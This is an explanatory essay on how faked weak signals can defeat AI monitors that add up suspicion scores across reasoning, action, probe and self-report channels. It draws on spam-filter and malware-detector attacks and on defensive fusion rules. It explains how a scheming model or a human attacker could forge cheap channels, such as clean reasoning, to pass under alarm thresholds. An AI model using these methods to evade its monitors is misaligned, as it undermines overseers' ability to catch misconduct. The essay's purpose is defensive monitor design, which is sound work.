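# Attacking the cheapest channel of a multi-signal AI monitor

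## Monitors that combine several signals

An AI monitor is a system that watches another AI system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Developers use monitors on chatbots, to catch people who want help with a crime, and on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An alarm may block the agent's next action or send the case to a human reviewer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that language models are now a common choice of monitor. They review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors have become the main way AI companies oversee their agents, and developers often build them from their own models.

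Many monitoring systems add up several kinds of evidence to get one suspicion score. This makes good statistical sense as long as no one has faked the evidence. But an adversary who knows how the score is calculated can ignore the best detector and fake whatever is easiest to fake until the total falls below the alarm level.

### What a monitor reads

A channel is one source of evidence that a monitor reads. The usual channels of an AI monitor are these:

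- The final output is the answer or piece of work that the model hands over.
- The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.
- Actions and tool calls are what an agent does outside itself, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message.
- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) instead of its words.
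- Self-report is what the model answers when someone asks it about its own conduct or aims.

Where several agents work together, their messages to one another make a further channel, which appears in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* next to activations, reasoning and actions. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

Each of these has weaknesses. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how reliable such evidence will remain. In a summary of that work, Taylor ranks chain of thought as the most informative signal available today. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for using it, but warns that it will miss some misbehaviour and recommends combining it with other methods. The channel may also be getting worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought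 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase control. The paper calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models scale. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), one recent OpenAI model, Astra, is already substantially better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 at working without a chain of thought, and also better at controlling one.

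Actions are harder for an agent to avoid, since it must act at some point to cause harm. Taylor therefore treats action-only monitoring as a minimum, which works where the harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not sufficient on its own. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that run their computation through the same layers several times. Monitors given only the "action", here the final answer, did much worse than monitors given the reasoning or all the messages. In some examples, the final answer had become too short to reveal anything.

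Activation probes need very little extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations they use, but they are brittle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, and they had to design new kinds of probe. A probe can also learn the wrong thing. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), the strongest instruction-trained probe for collusion between agents mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, which is little help against agents that decide to collude on their own.

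Taylor thinks that AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught at present, for example when someone reads their reasoning or when they admit it. Training models to confess is at an early stage, and experts disagree about whether it will generalise from training to deployment.

Developers respond by combining channels. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that proceeds from activation probes to a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

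### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a number for how suspicious a case looks, on one channel or overall. A threshold is the score above which the monitor raises the alarm. In Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, for example, a probe score above a threshold τ can trigger a misuse safeguard instead of letting the model continue.

Any threshold produces two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that set off the alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of guilty cases that don't. The detection rate is the share of guilty cases that do set it off. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

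Because harmful sessions are rare, the false-positive rate usually limits how useful a monitor can be. If a service had a million sessions a day and a hundred of them were harmful, a monitor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch 90 harmful sessions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless requests the most weight when they chose their thresholds. This made sense for cyber attacks, where harmful prompts look very much like ordinary questions from people defending a network.

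A monitor with several channels also needs a fusion rule, which turns the channel scores into one score or decision. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* follows a common pattern. It scores every agent on every message, combines those scores over rounds and agents into one risk value for the group, and raises an alarm when that value passes a threshold.

### Adding up independent evidence

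Probability theory supplies a natural fusion rule. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the party is guilty than if it is innocent. A ratio of 10 favours guilt, a ratio of 0.1 favours innocence by the same amount, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. If two channels are independent, in the sense that among the guilty (and likewise among the innocent) one channel's reading carries no information about the other's, then their likelihood ratios multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

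total log likelihood ratio = log likelihood ratio of channel 1 + log likelihood ratio of channel 2 + …

Suppose a monitor has two channels, each of which either flags a session or does not. The reasoning channel flags 80 percent of guilty sessions and 2 percent of innocent ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/2 = 40, with a natural logarithm of +3.69. No flag has a ratio of 20/98, about 0.20, with a logarithm of −1.59. The action channel is weaker. It flags 50 percent of guilty sessions and 10 percent of innocent ones, so its log-likelihood ratios are +1.61 for a flag and −0.59 for no flag.

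| Reasoning channel | Action channel | Share of guilty sessions | Share of innocent sessions | Likelihood ratio | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | +5.30 |
| flags | quiet | 40% | 1.8% | 22 | +3.10 |
| quiet | flags | 10% | 9.8% | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| quiet | quiet | 10% | 88.2% | 0.11 | −2.18 |

A quiet channel lowers suspicion. In the third row, the quiet reasoning channel almost exactly cancels the flag from the action channel. This is correct for honest data, because sessions with that pattern are about as common among the innocent as among the guilty.

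The probability that a flagged session involves misconduct also depends on the base rate. If one session in a thousand involves misconduct, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 999. Flags from both channels multiply those odds by 200, to about 1 to 5. That is a probability of 17 percent, so about five in six of these alarms would be false.

Adding the scores assumes that the channels are independent. If the second channel were a copy of the first, two flags would add up to +7.38, a likelihood ratio of 1,600, but the true likelihood ratio would still be only 40.

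### Why the likelihood ratio is the best ranking

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, under certain conditions, no rule detects more guilty cases at a given false-positive rate than one based on this ranking. The rule ranks all possible observations by likelihood ratio and raises the alarm from the top down until it reaches the chosen false-positive rate.

The table shows why. Suppose the developer accepts false alarms on at most 2 percent of innocent sessions. Flagging every session in the top row catches 40 percent of guilty sessions and 0.2 percent of innocent ones. Flagging the second row as well catches another 40 percent of guilty sessions and another 1.8 percent of innocent ones, which reaches the 2 percent limit with a detection rate of 80 percent. Replacing any of this with part of the third row would lower the detection rate, because each percentage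 point of false alarms there adds about one point of detection, compared with 22 in the second row and 200 in the first.

The proof assumes that the monitor knows how signals are distributed among the guilty and among the innocent, but in practice someone has to estimate both distributions from data. *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018) reviews methods for combining fingerprints, faces and other traits, and notes that fusion by likelihood ratio becomes suboptimal when the estimates deviate from the truth. A monitored party that reacts to the monitor can cause this deviation deliberately. The discount of 1.59 for clean reasoning comes from past guilty sessions, only a fifth of which had clean reasoning. Once guilty parties learn to keep their reasoning clean, that share rises and the correct discount shrinks towards zero, but a monitor using the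 old estimates still applies the full 1.59.

### Calibration comes before addition

Monitors usually output scores on their own scales rather than log likelihood ratios. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) instructs its monitor to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and suggests reading it as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately. Other monitors rate the severity of a failure from 1 to 10, and that rating can be low even when the failure is certain. These scales measure different things, so adding a 70 from one to a 7 from the other does not produce a useful score.

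Even a proper probability needs adjusting before it goes into the sum, because it already includes a base rate. A score of 90 out of 100 means odds of 9 to 1. That implies a likelihood ratio of 9 if the monitor started from even odds, but about 9,000 if it started from a probability of one in a thousand. Adding such scores from several monitors, even as log odds, counts the base rate once for each monitor.

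Calibration converts a raw score into a log likelihood ratio. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues (2010), in *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics*, give the example of a biometric system that returns a matching score of 4. The score is meaningless by itself, but if genuine matches score between 2 and 4, it strongly supports a match. Their method uses logistic regression to learn from labelled examples how far to shift and scale each channel's scores, then adds the results. Reliable channels end up with a wide range and dominate the sum. The common alternative, rescaling every channel to the range from 0 to 1, gives good and bad channels the same weight, so the worst ones mislead more often. In their tests on faces and fingerprints, the calibrated sum beat every fixed rule they compared it with.

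Language models need the same treatment. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), Apollo Research, which builds and tests monitors, had 16 models grade the severity of 2,904 coding-agent sessions from 1 to 10. An editing model had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, and a more elaborate pipeline that knew about the insertion set the reference grade. Apollo Research measured separately how well each judge ranked the sessions and how far its grades were from the reference. Good ranking is enough to find the fifty worst sessions, but the grades themselves must be right if they are compared with a fixed threshold or used in a sum.

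Some judges were harsh and others lenient. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed production data. The reference grade was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5, and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference grade was 2, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 a 3, and GPT-5.5 a 7. With the alarm set at 7, Opus would have missed the serious case and GPT-5.5 would have flagged the trivial one. Rescaling could help Opus, which graded the serious case higher, but not GPT-5.5, which gave both the same grade even though it had the smallest average error of any single judge in the study.

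Averaging judges from different companies helped because their biases partly offset each other. Asking the same judge again helped much less, since repetition averages out noise but not bias. Judges from the same family also tend to make similar errors. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A monitor that added the scores of two such judges as if they were independent channels would count much of the same evidence twice.

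The reference grades also came from language models, so the study shows agreement with a careful pipeline rather than with the truth. However, Apollo Research found that the pipeline matched its staff's judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. The bigger limitation here is that the failures were planted. The study did not test an agent that knows about the judge and tries to lower its grade.

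### Two adversaries

A person trying to misuse a model, for instance to break into a computer network, might want to attack a multi-signal monitor. So might a scheming model, which pursues aims its overseers do not share and hides that it does so. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's protection of its public products covers both misuse and misalignment.

A person attacking the monitor and a scheming model control different channels. The person writes the prompt and can influence the model's reasoning, actions and activations only through it. A scheming model writes the reasoning, chooses the actions and answers questions about itself.

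Either could learn the general shape of a fusion rule from published descriptions. In the rule Kramár and colleagues published, a very low or very high probe score settles the case, and only the cases in between go to a language model. OpenAI has published the order of its monitoring layers. Such descriptions may well be in a model's training data.

The exact weights and thresholds are harder to learn. A human attacker can make many attempts and use each block or pass to estimate the threshold. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt in this way. A scheming model will often be worse placed, since it may never see its scores and a single failed attempt could expose it. But if it works as a programmer inside the company, it might come across the monitor's code. And if the monitor is a model from its own family, the correlated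 errors that Apollo Research found suggest that it could estimate the monitor's grade by grading its own plan. We can mostly only guess how much today's models know about the rules used to judge them, so a cautious designer would assume that both adversaries know the form of the rule and have a fair idea of the weights.

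## How faked weak signals cancel a strong detector

A sum is a compensatory fusion rule, meaning that a good score on one channel can offset a bad score on another. An attacker can exploit this by forging the weaker channels, which means changing what they show without changing the underlying behaviour. The attacker doesn't need to alter the strong detector, which is the channel that best separates guilty cases from innocent ones when nobody is faking.

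### The cheapest way under the threshold

Write the total score as

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is the reading of channel i and wᵢ is its weight. The monitor raises the alarm when S exceeds a threshold T. If the channels are independent and their readings are calibrated log likelihood ratios, every weight is 1.

Suppose an attacker can lower the reading of channel i by dᵢ, up to some limit, at a cost of cᵢ per unit. The cost could be money, time or a part of the plan the attacker has to give up. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must lower the total by at least the gap, S − T, and wants to do so at the lowest total cost.

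The cheapest plan forges the channel with the highest wᵢ/cᵢ first, up to its limit, then moves to the next highest, and stops when the gap is closed. This is because one unit of spending on channel i lowers its reading by 1/cᵢ, and so lowers the total by wᵢ/cᵢ. If a plan spends on one channel while another with a higher ratio is still below its limit, moving a little of that spending to the second channel would lower the total further for the same money, so the plan can't be the cheapest.

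Here is an example with a threshold of 3 and four channels, each with a weight of 1:

| Channel | Reading | Limit on forging | Cost per unit | Weight / cost | Attacker lowers it by | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong detector | +5 | none | 50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5, so the attacker has to remove 2 points. Lowering channel A by 1.5 and channel B by 0.5 takes 2.5 units of effort. Lowering the strong detector by 2 would take 100, forty times as much. After the attack, the strong detector still reads +5, but the monitor raises no alert.

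The cheapest channel to attack is the one with the highest ratio of weight to effort per unit, which may not be the one that takes the least effort per unit. If channel B had a weight of 4, its ratio would be 2, twice that of A, even though B still takes twice as much effort per unit. The attacker would then close the whole gap by lowering B by 0.5, for a total effort of 1. Giving a channel more weight can therefore make the monitor easier to beat, even if another channel is easier to fake.

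The limits determine how strong a reading the weak channels can cancel. In the example, A, B and C can remove at most 4.5 points between them, so if the strong detector read more than 7.5, the attacker would have to forge it as well. For a channel that reports log likelihood ratios, the limit is the distance from its current reading to its most innocent possible reading. In the earlier example with a reasoning channel and an action channel, if both channels flagged a session, forging a quiet action channel lowers the session's score from 5.30 to 3.10, which is below a threshold of 4 but not a threshold of 3. Each additional channel that can lower suspicion lets the attacker reduce the score further.

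Forging signals in order of the ratio is guaranteed to be cheapest only if the attacker can forge in small steps. Suppose the gap is 2 points and the attacker has two all-or-nothing options. One removes 1.5 points at a cost of 1.5, and the other removes 2 points at a cost of 2.2. The first has the better ratio but leaves half a point, so an attacker who started with it would also need the second, for a total cost of 3.7. The second option alone closes the gap at a cost of 2.2.

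### How far a budget can move the score

A developer usually doesn't know the gap in advance, so it is useful to ask how far an attacker with a budget of B could lower the total. Ignoring the limits, an attacker with a constant cost per unit puts the whole budget into the channel with the best ratio:

largest shift = B × max(wᵢ/cᵢ)

Often, though, forging gets harder the further a reading has to move. A simple model of this is a total cost of ½Σcᵢdᵢ², in which the first small change to any channel is almost free and each further one costs more. The attacker then does best to spread the effort, until the last bit of spending buys the same reduction on every channel. This happens when each dᵢ is proportional to wᵢ/cᵢ. If dᵢ = k·wᵢ/cᵢ, spending the whole budget means that ½k²Σwᵢ²/cᵢ = B. Solving for k and adding up the reductions gives

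largest shift = √(2B Σwᵢ²/cᵢ)

With the costs in the example, channel A would supply 62 percent of the shift, B 31 percent, C 6 percent and the strong detector 1 percent. Doubling the shift would take four times the budget, compared with twice under constant costs.

Among weights that sum to one, those proportional to the costs make the worst case as small as possible. Let M be the largest ratio wᵢ/cᵢ. Then wᵢ is at most M·cᵢ for every channel. Summing over all channels gives 1 ≤ M·Σcᵢ, so M is at least 1/Σcᵢ, and it reaches that minimum only when all the ratios are equal. The same weights also minimise the second formula. In the example the costs sum to 63, so a budget of B could move the total by at most B/63, compared with B/4 under equal weights. The strong detector would get 79 percent of the weight and channel A less than 2 percent.

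This result ignores how informative each channel is. If the monitor gained a fifth channel that cost 1,000 per unit to forge but read the same for guilty and innocent cases, the rule would give it 94 percent of the weight, making the monitor very hard to manipulate but nearly useless. A designer has to balance how hard a channel is to forge against how informative it is, and economists have worked out weights that do this for scores that people try to game.

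Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested the special case in which every feature is equally hard to change. The best protection is then to make the weights as even as possible. If the absolute weights sum to one, a single change can move the score by at most the largest weight, which ranges from 1/d when d features are weighted equally to 1 when the score depends on one feature. They applied this to Drebin, a detector that adds up weights for features of Android apps, such as the permissions an app requests. They capped the weights during training, then simulated an attacker who knew the detector perfectly. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60 percent after two features were changed, while the capped version's fell that far only after fifteen. Without an attack, the capped version detected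 slightly less malware.

Spreading weight evenly keeps each feature's share small only when there are many features. Demontis and colleagues' detectors used 10,000, whereas an AI monitor with five channels must give its heaviest channel at least a fifth of the weight.

### Early evidence from spam filters

Much of the early evidence that this attack works comes from spam filters. The standard filter of the early 2000s, naive Bayes, adds up a log likelihood ratio for each word as if the words were independent. A word like "meeting" might lower the total and a word like "free" might raise it, so a spammer can lower the total by adding innocent words, without changing the sales pitch.

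In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost, and getting the message through earns a payoff. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that changes the verdict, and makes them only if they cost less than the payoff. Since a word is either present or absent, this is the all-or-nothing version of the problem, which is computationally hard in general. Dalvi and colleagues solved it approximately by rounding the scores and building up the solution from smaller problems. They also found a quick way to rule out an attack. No attack is worthwhile if the best available ratio of score reduction to cost is smaller than the gap divided by the payoff. In the worked example above, the gap is 2 and the best ratio is 1, so an attack would not be worthwhile if the payoff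 were less than 2.

The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each message that got through, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Even when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

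Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter the attack. For each innocent-looking message, it estimates the probability that a spammer produced it by making low-effort edits to a spam message. This filter missed only 93 messages under the added-words attack and blocked no legitimate mail. However, its design relied on knowing the spammer's strategy and the effort each edit required, while the spammer assumed that the old filter was still in use. When the two sides took turns adapting, they never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped counting as innocent, so spammers dropped them, and then the words began to look innocent again.

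Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers don't have perfect knowledge of the filter. They asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account and seeing which ones the filter blocks. For features that can vary continuously and without limits, at a constant cost per unit, they state the ratio rule: change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. To find that feature, the spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, then changes the blocked message to match the accepted one, feature by feature, until the verdict flips. The message is now close to the threshold, so the spammer can work out each other feature's relative weight from how far it has to move to flip the verdict. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For yes-or-no features with equal costs, Lowd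 and Meek could not guarantee finding the lowest-cost message, only one that costs at most twice the minimum.

They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with nearly 290,000 features. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which fits the weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. A simulated spammer with a dictionary of 23,000 words needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries to get a message past the naive Bayes filter, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries to get one past the maximum entropy filter. With only the 1,000 most common words, the spammer needed more changes (34 and 12) but far fewer queries (about 25,000 and 10,000). These medians exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a pair of messages to start from, 16 percent for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy.

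A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for word lists that would work on many messages. It measured how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through:

| Spammer's method | Test messages | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick words that are common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
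| Test words and use the first ones that help | about 3,100 and 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Test words and keep the most effective | about 62,000 and 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to beat with test messages because it relied heavily on a few features. The feature it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63 percent of the spam score reduction that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes.

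Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. The strongest word lists cut blocked spam by 87 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 percent for maximum entropy. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining depends on the filter relearning faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)".

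### How much of the rule an attacker must know

The attacker has to know whether a higher reading on each channel raises or lowers the monitor's overall score, but most other gaps in knowledge only increase the cost of the attack. In the worked example, an attacker who knew the order of the ratios but not the threshold might lower A and B as far as possible to be safe, at a cost of 3.5 instead of 2.5. An attacker who knew neither could forge all three weak channels to their limits for 23.5, still less than a quarter of the cost of forging the strong detector. If an attacker's estimate of each ratio is wrong by at most a factor of 2 in either direction, the channel with the highest estimate has a true ratio at least a quarter of the best one, so the attack costs at most four times the minimum, ignoring the limits on how far each channel can be forged.

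Getting the direction wrong is worse. Adding random dictionary words made Lowd and Meek's test messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with random words. But an attacker can often work out the direction without seeing the filter. For example, the 112 words in the first row of the table came from comparing old Reuters news articles with a public archive of spam.

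Demontis and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Among those who targeted the detector, the least informed knew only which features it used, and compared how often each one appeared in malware and in harmless apps. A better informed attacker also knew the training method and trained a substitute detector on similar data, and the best informed had the real weights. The least informed attack was weaker than the others. But with enough changes, it made malware look almost the same as harmless apps on every feature, and then no choice of weights could have separated them.

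Word lists that fool one kind of filter can also fool another. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found innocent words by attacking a simple classifier, then added them to spam aimed at filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. The filters missed all of the spam when the words were at the start of the email, 27 to 53 percent when they came after the first sentence, and only slightly more than usual when they were at the end. The first result may be misleading, because these filters read only 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a list of eleven or more unusual words at the start could have pushed most of the spam past that limit. The results for later positions are better evidence that the words themselves can fool other filters, though the list may have pushed out some of the spam there too.

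One early defence was to give less weight to evidence an attacker could guess. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to trust a word only if an attacker would struggle to guess whether it is in the recipient's vocabulary, so common words would count as neutral.

Attackers who can send queries need even less prior knowledge. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended Lowd and Meek's result to a broader family of detectors whose alarm region or safe region is convex (has no dents or holes). They showed that an attacker can find an evasion that requires close to the smallest possible change to the original attack, using a polynomial number of queries and without reconstructing the detector's boundary. Their attacker knows the features and can query any combination of them.

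An attacker can't always send many test messages. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to send, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. If a single failed attempt could expose a scheming model, the closest comparison is probably the table row with no test messages.

### Attacks on summed scores since 2005

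Later detectors, including commercial ones, have been vulnerable to the same attack. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. Security researchers found they could make it accept known malware by appending certain strings to the file, without changing the malicious code. They reported success on about 85 percent of the files they tried, while Cylance reported 50 percent in its own tests. The company responded by adding checks for tampering and for features with disproportionate weight, and by removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers would still be able to exploit the remaining features.

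More recent experiments give similar results. In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a malware detector caught 87.5 percent of malicious Windows programs. Adding 20 references to system functions typical of harmless software, without removing anything, reduced this to 30 percent.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tested a system in which a model answers many narrow questions about a file and a further step turns the results into a score. When harmless padding made up 25 percent of the model's input, only about 4 percent of the individual answers changed, and none of the model's overall verdicts did. But many small shifts together pushed scores across the threshold, and one version's detection rate fell from 88 to 50 percent on 111 malware files. The researchers also tried adding a warning from a separate check for attack strings. This made detection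 worse because the check had gone off more often on harmless files than on malware, so the scoring step treated a warning as evidence that a file was harmless.

Malware detectors and spam filters have thousands of features, so an attacker rarely runs out of innocent ones to add. A monitor with a handful of channels gives the attacker fewer signals to fake, but each one has more effect on the total score. The experiments therefore show that faked weak signals can cancel a strong one in real classifiers, but not how hard it would be to beat a particular AI monitor.

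*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains why a common type of neural network inherits the weakness. The first layer has a list of learned numbers for each feature and adds together the lists for the features that are present, so added harmless features can outweigh malicious ones in that layer, as in a simple weighted sum. The paper also describes how earlier researchers added features to evade the phishing detector then built into Chrome, and to cut the scores of PDFRATE, a detector of malicious PDF files, from nearly 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent.

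Herzog and colleagues' defence is a score that cannot fall when someone adds a feature. Earlier work had proved that this property is both necessary and sufficient to withstand attacks that only add features. In a monitor, the corresponding fusion rule lets a channel raise suspicion but never lower it. Detectors with this property have usually performed worse because they cannot use evidence that a file is harmless, and one earlier design lost about 13 percent of its detection rate. Herzog and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum, so nothing else in the file can cancel the strongest sign of malice. On Android apps, none of their five families of attack evaded the new detector, and it did as well as the best existing detectors when nobody was attacking. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can remove or disguise the incriminating features.

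## How much a signal is worth when it can be faked

The attack on a summed score works because the monitor gives a clean signal the weight that was appropriate when nobody was faking it. A monitor can correct for this by accounting for forgery in the likelihood ratio, which requires one more number, the probability that a guilty party forges the signal successfully.

### The most a clean signal can prove

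An exculpatory signal is one that lowers suspicion, such as reasoning with nothing wrong in it. Suppose an innocent party shows such a signal with probability h, and a guilty party who doesn't forge it shows it with probability g. With probability ε, a guilty party forges successfully. The channel then looks exactly as it would for an innocent party, so the signal appears with probability h. Altogether, a guilty party shows the signal with probability (1 − ε)g + εh, and the likelihood ratio in favour of innocence is

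h / ((1 − ε)g + εh)

Since (1 − ε)g can't be negative, the ratio is at most h/(εh) = 1/ε. If a fifth of guilty parties forge the signal, seeing it can multiply the odds of innocence by at most five.

If h = 0.9 and g = 0.01, the signal is 90 times as common among the innocent as among the guilty when nobody forges it. With ε = 0.2, guilty parties show it 18.8 percent of the time, nearly always because they forged it, and the ratio drops to about 4.8. A better detector hardly helps, because even if guilty parties never showed the signal without forging it (g = 0), the ratio would only rise to 5.

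The clean signal lowers the logarithmic suspicion score by 4.50 points if no guilty party forges it, but by only 1.57 if a fifth of them do. It can never lower the score by more than the logarithm of 1/ε, so an attacker can't gain more than that by forging it. In the earlier example with a reasoning channel and an action channel, quiet reasoning lowered the score by 1.59 points, which almost cancelled a flag from the action channel. If half of guilty parties forged quiet reasoning, it should lower the score by only 0.51, and the same pattern would score +1.10 instead of +0.02.

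Developers will rarely know ε, the probability that forging works, with much precision. For a single case, they should use its average over the possibilities, which even a small chance that forging is easy can raise substantially. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that forging works 1 percent of the time, but sees a 10 percent chance that attackers have a trick that always works. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, so the limit on the ratio, 1/ε, is about 9 instead of 100.

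### Why incriminating signals hold up better

Lacking a clean signal counts against a party whenever having one counts in its favour. In the example, 99 percent of guilty parties who don't forge lack the signal, compared with 10 percent of innocent ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 in favour of guilt. With ε = 0.2, 81.2 percent of guilty parties lack it, and the ratio is still about 8.1. In general, forging changes this ratio from R to (1 − ε)R + ε, so the ratio falls by at most a fraction ε.

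| Guilty parties who forge (ε) | Ratio for innocence when the signal is present | Limit (1/ε) | Ratio for guilt when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | none | 9.9 |
| 1% | 48 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The difference arises because forging moves guilty parties out of a large group and into a small one. Of every 100 guilty parties, 99 lacked the signal before and 1 had it. When a fifth of them forge the signal, about 81 lack it and 19 have it. The small group becomes 19 times as large, while the large one shrinks by less than a fifth. Innocent parties have no reason to forge evidence against themselves, so incriminating signals remain as rare among them as before.

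Frequent forging weakens even incriminating signals, as the last row of the table shows, but a signal that innocent parties almost never show can remain strong evidence. Suppose that when nobody forges, a channel flags 90 percent of guilty cases and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. If 90 percent of guilty parties learn to forge it, the ratio favoring guilt when there is a flag falls from 900 to 91. The ratio favoring innocence when there is no flag falls from 10 to 1.1. The monitor should therefore use the channel to raise suspicion and hardly ever to lower it, which is close to what Herzog and colleagues' malware detector does. Forging still does damage, because the flag now appears in only 9 percent of guilty cases.

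Incriminating signals also lose their advantage if a third party plants them, which someone might do to frame an innocent agent or to set off so many false alarms that reviewers stop taking them seriously. If planting succeeds in a fraction π of innocent cases, the same algebra limits an incriminating signal's ratio to 1/π. With planting in 2 percent of innocent cases and no forging by the guilty, the flag's ratio would fall from 900 to about 47.

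Honest mistakes can have the same effect, and DNA evidence is a good example. Suppose that one person in a billion shares the DNA profile from a crime scene, but that the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between different profiles. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

1 / (chance of a coincidental match + laboratory error rate × (1 − chance of a coincidental match))

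This comes to almost exactly 1,000, a millionth of what the rarity of the profile alone would give. If one person in a million shared the profile, the ratio would still be 999. So if the police found the suspect by searching a database, and the odds before the match were 1 to 1,000, the odds after it are only about even. To strengthen the evidence, the prosecution would have to show that this laboratory makes fewer errors, because a rarer profile would make almost no difference.

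### Channels that one act can forge

Adding channels is an obvious way to get past the limit of 1/ε. Suppose there are three channels, each with h = 0.9, g = 0.01 and ε = 0.2 as before. Three clean readings would have a ratio of 90³, or 729,000, if nobody forged them. If guilty parties forge each channel independently, the ratio drops to about 4.8³, or 110, which is still useful.

Now suppose that one act forges all three. A guilty party then shows three clean readings with probability 0.8 × 0.01³ + 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.146. An innocent party does so with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The ratio is just under 5, so the second and third channels have added almost nothing to the first. With n such channels, the formula becomes

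hⁿ / ((1 − ε)gⁿ + εhⁿ)

which can't exceed 1/ε however large n is. A monitor that treats the channels as independent would take 4.70 points off the suspicion score when the correct discount is 1.61. To avoid this, it should group together the channels that a single act can forge and apply one limit to the whole group.

Requiring a separate act to forge each channel doesn't make the channels independent either. If a fifth of guilty parties are skilled enough to forge every channel and the rest can't forge any, the limit is still 5. The channels are independent only if a party who forges one is no more likely than other parties to forge the rest. Repeated DNA tests have the same problem. A second test guards against a mistake in the first, but not against contamination that happened before the laboratory divided the sample.

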